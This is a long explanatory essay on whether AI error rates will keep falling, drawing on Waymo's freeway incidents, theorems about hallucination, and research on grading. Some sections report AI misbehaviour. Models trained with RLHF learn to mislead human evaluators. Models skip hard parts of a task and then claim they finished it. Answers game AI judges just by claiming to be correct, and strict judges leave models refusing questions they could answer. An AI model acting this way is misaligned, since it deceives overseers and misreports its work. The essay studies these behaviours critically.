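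In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. In May, Waymo told FOX Business that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). If that was still true in the autumn, eleven incidents in forty days is about one in 36,000 passages, close to the rarest modes in the worked example. The rate on freeways alone must be higher, since many of those passages were presumably on ordinary streets.

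These errors were easy to notice. In the CBS News article *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, a passenger whose robotaxi drove through a construction zone in May, said he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance while the car sped up. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

The comparison with driving therefore supports Karpathy on how long rare failures last more than it supports the idea that a product must wait until they are gone. Waymo carried hundreds of thousands of people a week, apparently more safely than human drivers, while it still had failures of this kind. It then lost the use of a whole class of roads because of a handful of them, in which nobody was hurt. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, has criticised aggregate safety figures for giving too little weight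 to such unusual cases, Infobae reports. A company that uses AI for accounts or contracts could likewise have a good average record and still lose a client's or regulator's permission after one strange failure.

### Fixes that fail and fixes that spread

The formula rests on some generous assumptions. It supposes that every fix works, that somebody notices every failure and that modes don't overlap.

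Waymo's school bus recall shows that a fix can fall short. The company recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports the federal regulator's finding that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, Waymo solved much of the problem, but later than it thought.

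Imperfect fixes and unnoticed failures both slow the decline, and their effects multiply. If half of all fixes work and people notice one failure in five, only one failure in ten gets fixed, and developers need 10,000 tests to achieve the decline the formula predicts after 1,000. Failures that nobody notices because they look right never get fixed, however many tests developers run.

Failure modes overlap when one output contains more than one kind of error. A report with a false date and a miscalculated total would still be unacceptable even if developers eliminated false dates. When modes overlap, adding their rates overstates the initial failure rate, and removing one mode helps less than the formula predicts.

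Optimists mainly reply that the formula underestimates how much each fix helps, because a model can generalise. Suppose the thousand rare modes in the example are 20 families of 50, and fixing any member fixes its whole family. Each family then causes 0.25% of attempts to fail, so tests find it much sooner. After 1,000 tests, the total failure rate is about 0.4% instead of 4.8%. The near disappearance of invented academic references seems to be a fix of this kind, since developers could hardly have removed the false titles one at a time.

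Patel put a version of this reply to Karpathy. He suggested that much of the decade spent developing self-driving cars went into basic perception and common sense, such as understanding somebody who waves a car down the road. Language models now get those abilities from their general training, so moving one into a new field might be like moving a finished driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed that newer models generalise better but doubted that they do so "completely out of the box".

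Waymo's record gives him some support. Its cars encounter more than 10,000 construction zones a day, and a recall had targeted that problem, but this did not fully carry over to closed freeway lanes. Even a new city may be harder than Patel's comparison suggests. Clubic notes that in the insurers' study, Waymo had 4% more crashes than human drivers in Austin, although it had far fewer overall. But a driverless car is a narrower system than a large language model, so its failures to generalise are not conclusive evidence of what a language model will do.

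Generalisation also has a drawback. When programmers patch ordinary software, most of the code stays the same, but retraining a language model to fix a fault can change how it handles unrelated requests, as may have happened with free ChatGPT's October update.

In the worst case, every new version would replace the old failure modes with a similar set of new ones. If each version went through 10,000 tests before the next was released, the developer would get the failure rate down to 3.0% each time, but never lower. This case is extreme because real models keep most of what their predecessors did well. Mungel advises companies to turn every incident into a test and rerun all the tests after each change. This protects customers from the return of old failures but doesn't detect new ones.

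### Harder work as systems improve

As systems improve, people give them harder tasks, which also bring kinds of failure that no earlier testing could have found. A user whose chatbot reliably summarises contracts may ask it to draft one and, once the drafts are good enough, to negotiate one.

Suppose that each year a tenth of a company's requests to an AI are of a new kind, that the AI fails on 20% of these, and that a year of fixes brings the failure rate for each new kind down to 1%. The overall failure rate is then 2.9% every year. Even if the AI never failed on the older kinds, the overall rate would still be 2%.

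Waymo's freeway trouble fits this pattern, because the company took on freeways only after years of practice on city streets. Waymo has also cut back on difficult driving. After one of its cars continued into a flooded road in April 2026, the company first responded by excluding more roads where flooding was likely, according to FOX Business. A developer can reduce errors by giving up difficult work, but customers then have to do that work themselves.

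Users may hold the failure rate steady without meaning to. A firm that tolerates one bad result in twenty has a reason to keep giving AI harder work until about one result in twenty is bad. A better model would then do more valuable work at the same failure rate.

This argument gives good reason to think people will keep encountering AI errors, but it is weak against the claim that errors will disappear from most tasks. In the company with a constant 2.9% failure rate, nine in ten requests are of kinds that now fail only 1% of the time. Plenty of work also doesn't get harder. A clerk who copies addresses from scanned forms has no harder version of the job to give the model, so errors could become very rare for that clerk while a colleague who negotiates contracts with the same model still finds them every week.

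## The view that some errors cannot be trained away

Errors in even the clerk's simple copying will nearly disappear only if further training keeps removing them. Some critics think no language model can be trained to that point, because errors come from how these models work. Emily Bender told O'Brien in 2023 that the problem was "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". She argued that a language model estimates how likely different strings of words are and repeatedly picks a plausible next word, so it only ever makes things up, and when a reader finds the result correct, "that is by chance".

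Chance can't be the whole explanation, since chatbots almost never get the capital of France wrong. But a more careful version of Bender's argument is that training a model to produce likely text does not separately favor true sentences over false ones that read just as well. Two groups of researchers have proved theorems based on versions of this idea, and people now cite the theorems as proving more than they do. The consultancy AlixPartners' *Why AI Is Still Confidently Wrong* (2026) recommends OpenAI's paper on hallucination as the clearest account of AI errors and tells business leaders that such errors cannot be "engineered out". But the OpenAI paper's authors believe that hallucinations are avoidable.

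### Judging text and producing it

In that paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors study base models, which have learned to predict a huge body of text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. Kalai and his co-authors assume that the text contains no false statements, so bad data can't be the cause of any errors.

Their proof compares writing with a task that looks easier, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this test come from the training text and are valid. The other half are random picks from all the plausible false statements. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It accepts a statement if that probability is greater than 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. The authors then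 prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often statements the model would accept occur in its own writing and how often they occur in the training text. Ordinary training keeps this gap small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by raising or lowering the probability of all these statements together.

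The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the model can misjudge a statement. If it accepts a false statement, it must also write that statement with a probability above the cut-off, which is at least twice the statement's share of the test. If it rejects a true statement, it has given that statement too little probability. A calibrated model must still produce low-probability statements about as often as the training text does, and because few of the available low-probability statements are true, most of the ones it writes will be false.

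Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the model rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the model's error rate in judging is 50%. δ is zero because the model accepts nothing. The formula gives an error rate in writing of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and a model that picks a date at random is wrong 99.7% of the time.

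### Facts that appear once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often facts that a model has never seen will come up, even though nobody can list those facts. For example, if a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were each the only one of its species so far, about a fifth of the next birds should belong to new species.

The same reasoning works for birthdays. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. If users ask about people in the same proportions, about one question in five will concern somebody whose birthday the model has never seen, and it can only guess. After small deductions for lucky guesses and sampling error, the theorem implies that a calibrated base model that answers these questions will get at least 18% of them wrong. It has also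 been proved that some calibrated model would get no more than about 20% wrong, so the estimate is close to the true minimum. The theorem is only useful with a lot of data. With only 1,000 mentions, the deduction for sampling error is larger than 100%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum error rate.

This result is useful because it concerns the rate of falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, points out that a model which gives every possible string some probability will obviously produce a falsehood eventually. Such a model might still produce only one falsehood in a billion answers.

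The theory also helps predict which errors will fade. Base models learn spelling and capital cities well because spelling follows regular rules and capital cities appear often in text. Other errors arise because a model is badly suited to a task. When the researchers asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", probably because language models read text in fragments rather than letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

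Invented references seem to be the same kind of error as miscounted letters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in Nature, that most publications appear in many places, so few should be one-off facts. They suggest that language models invented references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, it makes sense that newer models have almost stopped inventing them. But more reliable storage can't supply a birthday that isn't in the training text.

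### Ways around the bound

Kalai and his co-authors argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that never states a falsehood, because it answers only the questions it can look up in a database or work out with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

The bound does not limit such a system, because its δ is large. If the training text always gives a date when somebody asks for a birthday, a model that always replies "I don't know" has a δ of 100%, and the bound drops below zero. The model imitates its training text poorly, which is what a user should want here. Developers can train a model to behave this way after the base model is finished.

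This need not conflict with Raza Habib's hope of reducing hallucinations by preserving the calibration that models start with. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 already contains the information it needs to abstain, and it produces a falsehood only when it outputs a date anyway.

A model can also look up facts it lacks, such as a birthday that a search engine can find. When the search finds nothing, the model again has to guess or answer "I don't know." In the blog post that accompanied the paper, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI concedes that accuracy will never reach 100% because nobody can determine the answers to some real questions. Bender is therefore right that training can't make a model answer everything correctly, but the theorem doesn't support her further claim that the model must fill the gaps with falsehoods.

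### The argument from computability

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a broader conclusion with a different argument. They imagine a world where every question has exactly one right answer, and call the full set of these answers the ground truth. By their definition, a model hallucinates if at every stage of its training it gets at least one question wrong.

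They then list the models and the questions, and construct a ground truth that contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 answers | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 answers | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 answers | no | no | no |
| Ground truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once, however long the list is. A small change to the argument makes each model wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to question 100, for example, must now differ from the answers of all the first 100 models, which is possible if answers can be longer than yes or no. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), which repeats the argument, calls such a ground truth a "nemesis".

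The theorem shows that for any model a computer can run, there is a possible set of right answers on which it fails, but it doesn't follow that the model fails on the actual right answers. The proof constructs its set of answers to differ from what the models output, whereas the date of the Battle of Hastings was settled without reference to any model. Xu and colleagues apply their result to real systems on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real one, but that doesn't show that the questions people ask have right answers like those in the proof.

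They do name some real tasks that are out of reach. One is to list every string of a given length that uses only two letters. For 40 letters there are about 1.1 trillion, far too many for a chatbot to write out, though it can reply that the list is too long. Another is to decide, for any two statements in first-order logic, whether one follows from the other, which no computer program can always do. These limits apply to ordinary software too, and very little office work runs into them.

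Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result, like Kalai's bound, leaves two ways a model might avoid hallucinating. Their theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information from a database or search engine, and a model that never answers never hallucinates. But a model that answers at least some unfamiliar questions will still be wrong in some possible world.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

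*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the theorem and concludes from the infinite number of wrong answers that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This does not follow, because a model can have infinitely many wrong answers and still rarely give one. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on. If a model is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others, users encounter an error only about once in a million questions.

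Suzuki and his co-authors start from a stronger version of the pessimistic theorem, in which a single ground truth makes every possible model answer infinitely many questions wrongly. They prove that, whatever the ground truth is, a suitable training method can still push the probability of a wrong answer below any chosen level, given enough error-free examples drawn from the same mix of questions that users ask.

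Their method has no practical use, as they admit. It memorises every example and returns a blank for any question it hasn't seen. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion possible ten-character inputs, and a usable system would have to handle much longer ones. The proof succeeds as a reply to Xu and colleagues, because it shows that computability alone doesn't explain why chatbots make mistakes as often as they do. But it gives no reason to think that developers will ever have enough data to make those mistakes negligible.

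It also fits Kalai's bound better than one might expect. If the set of facts were fixed, a larger training text would repeat more of them, so fewer would appear only once and the minimum error rate would fall. In reality, new facts keep appearing as people are born and prices change.

### Why models guess

Chatbots rarely abstain, even though abstaining can avoid falsehoods. The second half of *Why language models hallucinate* attributes this to the test scoring that optimists want to change, which penalizes a wrong answer no more than "I don't know".

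If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, a model that is 30% likely to be right earns 0.3 − 0.7*L* points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing at 30% | Better choice | Confidence at which guessing starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | Guess | Above 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | Abstain | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | Abstain | 75% |
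| 9 | −6.0 | Abstain | 90% |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only a little. Benchmark scores influence which training data and designs developers choose, so models can keep guessing even when nobody wants them to.

Results from OpenAI's own models show how misleading such scores can be. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and left 1% unanswered, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and left 52% unanswered. The older model is slightly more accurate, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4, both below the zero a model would get by never answering.

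Kalai and his co-authors want the established benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the penalty in each question. The right penalty depends on the situation, because a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry may do a lot. A model given the penalty can guess in the first case and decline to answer in the second.

### The price of fewer wrong answers

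In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues tested some of this on four leading models of late 2025. They asked each model the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first normally and then with a check in which the model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The paper reports each model's accuracy and its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers. The shares of wrong and missing answers can be worked out from these by subtraction, to within about a percentage point because of rounding.

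| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Unanswered, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one third from Claude, which already abstained often. Every model also lost some right answers. Gemini lost 10 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 19 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. GPT-5 lost 7 to avoid 30, which is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does only a quarter as much harm. But nearly half of GPT-5's questions then went unanswered. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard,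 and the models had no special tuning, so these losses would probably be much smaller in everyday use.

On ordinary accuracy, the check made all four models look worse, which gives a developer a reason to leave it out. When the researchers added the scoring rule to each question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. (With no penalty, the model used its second attempt to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.)

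Stating the rule helped even without the check. With a one-point penalty, Grok's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, while Gemini's rose only from 0.43 to 0.46. The models abstained more as the penalty grew, but still far too little. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than leaving the whole test blank.

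This experiment changed what the models read, but other researchers have begun to change how models are trained. A fixed penalty during training teaches a model one level of caution for every purpose, whether the user wants a quiz answer or a drug dose. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains models to follow a confidence target that can vary, and reports that they largely keep their general abilities. *CalibraRL* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that look things up. A wrong answer always loses at least one point, and loses more the more confident the model was, so a model can't gain from a wrong answer by hedging.

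Users, however, rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be, so even a model that follows instructions perfectly would have to guess how much an error matters to them. And a model can abstain only when it has some sign that its answer may be wrong. After the check, Gemini still answered 9% of the questions wrongly. In each case, it had answered twice and judged the two answers consistent. A user who asked again to make sure would probably have got the same wrong answer.

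## The view that training leaves the errors nobody notices

When a model consistently repeats a wrong answer, as Gemini did, developers can't correct it unless somebody notices the error. Some researchers think this limits what training can achieve, and that most of the errors left in AI systems will be ones that look right.

On this view, developers remove the errors that graders and users notice, because they train models on graders' verdicts and users' complaints. But whether people notice an error depends on how it looks as well as on how wrong it is. Somebody checking a summary of a lease will probably question a rent of £12 a month. The same person may not realise that the summary leaves out the tenant's duty to repair the roof, which could cost far more. Training therefore removes more errors like the absurd rent than errors like the missing duty, and a growing share of the remaining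 errors are ones that people miss. Other errors survive because they are too rare for testers to encounter, but an error that people miss can survive even if it happens every day.

The weak form of the argument is that training removes obvious errors faster than subtle ones. The strong form is that training also produces new errors that look right, because a model gets the same reward for a convincing mistake as for a correct answer.

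### When obvious errors go first

Suppose a system makes obvious errors in 8% of its outputs and subtle errors in 2%. Graders catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, and each round of training removes exactly the share they catch.

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with obvious errors | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Outputs with subtle errors | 2% | 1.6% | 1.28% |
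| Outputs with any error | 10% | 2.4% | 1.36% |
| Subtle errors as a share of all errors | 20% | 67% | 94% |
| Average catch rate | 76% | 43% | 24% |
| Unnoticed errors as a share of outputs | 2.4% | 1.36% | 1.03% |

After two rounds, errors are about seven times rarer. The graders would think the improvement was much larger, because the errors they notice have fallen by a factor of 23, from 7.6% of outputs to 0.33%. The errors they miss have fallen by only a little more than half.

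In this example, the average catch rate drops only because there are fewer obvious errors. No single error became harder to spot, so a falling catch rate alone doesn't show that newer models make individually subtler mistakes.

The weak form of this view supports the forecast that errors will become hard to notice, and it doesn't contradict the forecast that they will then disappear from most tasks. Suppose subtle errors start at 2% of outputs. If graders keep catching a fifth of them, unnoticed errors fall below 0.1% of outputs after 13 rounds. If graders never caught any, the rate would stay at 2%, and the graders would eventually think the system was flawless.

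*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that the mix of errors changed after researchers trained a model on the quality of its mathematical reasoning as well as on its final answers. "Miracle steps", in which the model jumps to an answer without valid reasoning, fell from 175 cases to 50. Cases in which it ignored the conditions for an operation fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions fell only from 213 to 167. Unverified assumptions rose from about a third of these three kinds of error to about half. They are presumably harder to notice than miracle steps, but the counts don't measure this.

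### How training could make errors look right

Graders can only penalise the errors they notice. Suppose a model fails 40% of the time and graders catch half of the failures. Out of 100 outputs, they reject 20 and approve 20 wrong ones. If training halves the failure rate, they reject 10 and approve 10 wrong ones. If training instead leaves the failure rate unchanged but halves the share of failures that graders catch, they also reject 10 but approve 30 wrong ones.

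Both changes earn the model the same reward, so the result depends on which is easier to learn. Learning to give the right answer may well be easier when the model can nearly do the task, but when the task is beyond its abilities, training can only make its answers look better.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence of this from experiments with people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model predicts people will rate highly.

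In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the full passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

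| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong human verdicts, before and after training | Catch rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

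The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their work more often. The weak form can't explain the lower catch rates, because the researchers calculated them only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Carelessness doesn't explain them either, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540.

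Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Untrained models also sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, the model supported one wrong answer about academic publishing with precise figures for the economic benefits of open access, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

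Trained models' incorrect programs were more tangled than untrained models' and had fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

### Doubts about the experiment

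In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The language model often couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check answers because it wasn't given the passage, so a more persuasive argument was almost the only way left to raise the score.

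The critics then repeated the version with general preferences, but gave both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than chance, but the pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not reappear. The original result therefore seems to depend on the choice of model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

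Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was part of the design, since human evaluators often work with limited information too. But the paper had presented its method as standard practice and hadn't mentioned these limits. A developer who wanted accurate answers about a passage would let the model read it.

The critique doesn't undermine all of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, the software cut about 35% of the prompts short, so the model received the whole problem in most cases. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and note that this has happened in commercial products trained on user feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

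The experiment is still a fair picture of what can happen when a model can't find the right answer and its grader can't check the answer it gives. Real work sometimes meets both conditions. A manager might ask a model why sales fell, upload only half of the relevant spreadsheets, and have no way to test the explanation.

Fluri also co-wrote a broader critique with Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026). It argues that many studies that describe AI misbehaviour in human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

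### Evidence since 2024

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also compared models before and after RLHF. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, an increase of 48%. On a test called Marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Such language makes errors harder to identify, though it isn't always an error itself, since a vague answer may contain nothing false.

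Developers also use AI models to judge answers when no answer key exists, and these judges can be easier to fool than people. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), an AI judge scored answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Some answers got high scores just by claiming to be correct. When the researchers had a model regrade such answers and told it not to reward the claims alone, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. At one stage of training, the judge gave full marks to all eight answers on 41% of the questions, so the rubric could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones on those questions. A human reader might well see through a mere claim of correctness, so an error that escapes an AI judge isn't necessarily subtle.

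Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what a model carries over from its judge to new questions. In 814 training runs, they taught two small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised that answer for that one question. On the training questions, judges were 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to approve wrong answers from the models they had trained, but on new questions they were only 3 points more likely.

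This is evidence against a simple version of the strong form, in which each falsehood a judge accepts teaches the model to produce more like it. But the judges' stylistic preferences did carry over. Training with a grader that favoured long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs. Style affects how convincing an error looks, so training can make new errors more persuasive without teaching the model new falsehoods. Longer answers aren't always worse, though. After one judge led a model to answer in full sentences, the model correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously got wrong in one set.

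Strict judges caused another kind of error. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The model then refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. Anyone who asked for the capital of Yugoslavia would notice the refusal, but a developer monitoring only overall accuracy and abstention would see nothing unusual.

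These experiments used much weaker models than the best commercial ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes long, difficult projects with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often skipped the harder parts and then claimed to have finished, giving long lists of what they had done, sometimes with check marks. When asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. The post argues that models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it, especially when the work is hard to check.

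That is one person's experience with unusually demanding work, and Anthropic has since released newer models. The author expects that the behaviour comes mainly from poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training, but does not claim to have shown this. A single question was also often enough to expose the incomplete work. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is more optimistic about oversight and argues that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly. Both posts can be right, because a grader with a few minutes may miss something that a careful reviewer would find in an afternoon.

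### Tests, better graders and consequences

Optimists reply that automatic tests and formal proofs reward a model for being right, regardless of how its work looks. Wen and colleagues' results support this view. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and programs that passed every test, accuracy rose, and the share of errors people caught fell much less than under the flawed rewards.

This reply is strong for formal mathematics and for software with thorough tests. Redwood Research notes that a model can also have several other models write tests, so that one bad test is less likely to spoil the result. But an automatic test measures only what it covers. The two easiest tests in the programming experiment were also automatic, and training on them produced programs that fooled people. A model can also reach a correct final answer through an unjustified step, which checking only the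 answer would miss. In one of Redwood's trials, an AI completed what looked like three to twelve months of software work, but the code was low quality. The author later found methods that would probably have made it mostly acceptable.

Better graders help with work that has no automatic test. If graders in the worked example caught 60% of subtle errors instead of 20%, two rounds of training would reduce unnoticed errors to about 0.14% of outputs instead of 1.03%. Tripling the catch rate makes unnoticed errors more than seven times rarer because graders catch more errors in each round and miss fewer of those that remain.

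Researchers are finding ways to improve AI graders. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a rubric that asked for a definition of convergence without making the word's meaning clear, so an answer that explained it wrongly received full marks. The paper uses an adversarial search to find gaps like this and improve the rubric. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) combined several AI judges when training a model on medical and scientific questions. A simple average of the scores did no better than the best single judge, but giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out the answers the judges disagreed about most did better than any judge alone.

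Combining judges doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a majority vote of five judges still made the two models refuse to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew, because the judges doubted the same answers. Better graders therefore help most when they can check answers against an independent source, such as the full lease behind a summary, and less when experts disagree about what a good answer is.

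Human graders also become less useful as a system approaches the level of the best experts. Manheim gives the example of chess in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. For decades, grandmasters could have ranked chess programs by grading their moves, but this would have stopped working by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters prefer don't always win. Programs kept improving because people could measure them by whether they won.

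Even when nobody notices an error at first, its consequences may reveal it. This happens when the result comes soon, is easy to see and clearly follows from the AI's work. For example, a program crashes, a driverless car hits something or a judge looks up a cited case that doesn't exist. It is much less likely in business strategy, where a bad recommendation may take years to fail and managers can blame the market.

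Medicine falls between these cases. Manheim imagines an AI that detects a cancer no doctor can see on the scan. Doctors would count the diagnosis as a mistake unless somebody checked a year later whether the patient had developed cancer. Training on their verdicts would then remove some correct answers as well as preserve errors that look right.

Even when users discover the consequences, developers need to hear about them. A user who rates an answer as soon as it appears is judging how it looks. To address this, *RLHS* (2025) simulates what happens later before collecting feedback, but a simulation can reveal only the consequences it includes.

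The Redwood post gives about a 45% chance that the problems it describes will be virtually gone within a year on similar work, and about a 70% chance that they will be greatly reduced. It expects the more noticeable versions to improve first. It considers similar problems very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is hardly easier than doing it.

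## How fast failure rates are falling on ordinary work

Redwood Research's estimates cover one kind of failure over one year. Two other groups have measured progress across many tasks and several generations of models. Their results imply dates for near-perfect work that differ by up to ten years.

Suppose AI models fail 35% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, who ask experienced workers to rate AI answers, have found a trend that implies the failure rate will take ten to twelve years to fall to 1%. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models mainly on software tasks, has found a trend that implies two to four years.

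### Ratings by experienced workers

The MIT study projects success rates for 2030 on tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue. Mertens and colleagues started with 18,786 of them and used GPT-4 to pick out those where a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of about 150 words each. For each example, a worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated answers from five AI models. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 7 out of 9, meaning it was usable without edits.

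The researchers have published two versions.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Over 17,000 | Over 60,000 |
| Time for the failure rate to halve, from five-minute to 24-hour tasks | 2.4 to 3.2 years | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| The same for a one-hour task | 2.7 years | About 2.4 years |
| Projected success rate | 80% to 95% by 2029 | 88% to 97% by 2030 |

The figure of 2.4 years for a one-hour task is calculated from the coefficients in the July version. The July projection looks more optimistic than the April one mainly because it is for a later year. On the July trend, the range for 2029 would be about 83% to 96%, almost the same as in April.

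Cutting the failure rate from 35% to 1% requires slightly more than five halvings. That would take 12 to 16 years at the April rates and 11 to 14 years at the July rates. For the one-hour task, the July figure gives about 12 years.

These calculations assume that the halving time stays constant, but Mertens and colleagues warn in a footnote to the April version that it doesn't. They measured it around December 2024, when models still failed about a third of one-hour tasks. In their statistical model, the odds of success (the number of successes for each failure) grow steadily by about 51% a year. Cutting the failure rate from 35% to 1% means raising the odds from 1.9 to 1 to 99 to 1, a 53-fold increase that takes 9.7 years. Models' failure rate on one-hour tasks fell to 35% in about October 2024, so it would reach 1% in mid-2034. Mertens and colleagues' own rough extrapolation is similar,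 with near-perfect success at producing work of average quality by 2035.

Sampling error in the yearly gain changes the 9.7-year estimate by only about a year either way. A larger worry is that the trend comes from six quarters of model releases, and even on five-minute tasks the best models in that period failed about a fifth of the time. No failure rate in the study was near 1%, so the estimate depends on the odds of success continuing to grow at the same pace.

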